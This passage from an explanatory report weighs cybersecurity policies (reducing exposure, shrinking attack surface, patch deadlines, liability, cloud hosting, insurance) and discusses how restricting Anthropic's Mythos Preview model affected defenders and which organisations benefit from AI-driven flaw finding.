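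Taking machines off the open internet works even when no patch exists. It would have stopped WannaCry at many hospitals and might have protected the server with the medical-imaging program. If the risks are independent, a company with 20 servers that strangers can reach, each with a 2% yearly chance of a break-in, has a 33% chance of at least one break-in a year. Leaving only five reachable lowers that to about 10%. Nobody seems to have measured how much reducing exposure in this way cuts break-ins across many real organisations.

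Software makers can do something similar inside a program by removing or restricting the parts that a stranger can reach. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had Claude look for such opportunities in 25 open-source projects, and it flagged 493. The researcher Halvar Flake calls reducing the attack surface "the one thing that reliably works". Removing code also removes any flaws in it that nobody has found yet.

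Governments can set deadlines for patching. CISA gave federal agencies about 20 days, until the end of November, to patch the Outlook flaw. That would be too slow against a mass attack like the one on Exchange, and CISA's deadlines bind only federal agencies. Deadlines may still speed up patching a little. In Moody's data, companies patched exploited flaws, many of which are on official lists, about three weeks sooner than other flaws, but they would probably hurry to fix flaws under attack even without a deadline.

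Liability would make software makers pay for some of the harm caused by flaws in their products, which would give them a reason to prevent it. The European Union's revised product liability directive treats software as a product, but it will apply only to products sold from 9 December 2026, so there are no results yet. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company could not use it to recover the cost of a break-in. Liability for makers also would not address the most common weakness of trailing-edge organisations, which is failing to install fixes that already exist. Making those organisations liable to their customers would do more about that, though some could not pay.

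Cloud hosting shifts patching to the provider's specialists, which helped in the Exchange attacks but not in the MOVEit attacks. No published figure compares break-in rates at similar organisations with and without cloud hosting.

Insurers can require defences such as a second proof of identity at sign-in, which the firewalls in the FortiGate campaign lacked. Well-run companies are more likely to meet such requirements, so lower claims among companies that meet them would not prove that the requirements work. Small organisations would not benefit if they had no insurance or if their insurer didn't check for these defences.

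### A head start for defenders

Anthropic's reason for restricting Mythos Preview was that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

How much time restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders depends on how quickly other models catch up. AISI's estimate of the lag implies that freely downloadable models would match Mythos Preview within four to seven months, and GPT-5.5 matched it on one simulated network much sooner. Schneier denies that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, restricting it achieved little, though AISI's tests suggest that it briefly had a lead.

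Four to seven months is barely enough time to protect users. If Anthropic reported a flaw on the first day, the maintainer fixed it in two weeks, and half the affected machines had the fix 107 days after that, four months would have passed. If the maintainer used the full 90 days that researchers usually allow before they publish, it would be six and a half months. Anthropic reported most flaws later than the first day. By 2 November, close to the end of the estimated period, maintainers had fixed 629 of the flaws Anthropic had found in open-source software. Mozilla and Microsoft could do much more in the same time because they fix their own products and send out the updates themselves.

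The head start also helped mainly against newly discovered flaws. The attackers in the autumn mostly succeeded with cheap models and familiar weaknesses. Keeping the strongest models from criminals protects only organisations defended well enough that an attacker would need a new flaw, because weaker models can already break into the others. For those better-defended organisations, a few months may matter a great deal.

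Restricting access also hurts defenders. A small software maker outside the programme had to search its code with weaker tools during those months. Anthropic pointed out that public models could already find many flaws, so the maker could still find some of its own, but it had less reason than a bank or a browser company to know it should look.

### Who the new defences protect

Healey expects AI defence to benefit mainly a rich minority of organisations and the customers of large platforms, while others keep running old systems they can't afford to replace or monitor. The opposing view is that a single fix protects everybody. Anthropic argues that repairing its partners' code reduces the risk to billions of users. For example, a village sports club gets the same new version of Firefox as an investment bank, and neither pays for the search for flaws that made it safer.

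The two views mostly concern different machines. Phones, browsers and cloud email update themselves, so even their poorest users benefit from central patching. For these products, Healey's second group, the customers of large platforms, includes nearly everyone. Servers that organisations run themselves do not benefit in the same way, and attackers broke into servers of this kind in the Exchange and FortiGate campaigns.

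Central patching can make a company that patches slowly less safe. A company that installs Microsoft's updates six weeks late, close to the median delay Verizon found, would have had around 140 publicly known, unpatched flaws on its machines at any time in late 2025, when Microsoft fixed about 100 a month. At the average rate of October and November 2026, it would have about 1,700. Attackers will use only a few of these, but by Rescorla's reasoning, the company would have been safer if nobody had searched for flaws, unless attackers would soon have found the same ones themselves.

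The programmes also choose what to search by its importance. Patch the Planet invites applications from maintainers of software the world depends on, and Glasswing began with the most widely used software. This is a reasonable way to protect the most people, but it leaves out the obscure software that automated searching has newly put at risk. For example, neither programme is likely to reach a booking system that a dental practice buys from a supplier with 300 customers. The practice can benefit only if the supplier runs a search itself and has someone to fix the flaws it finds.
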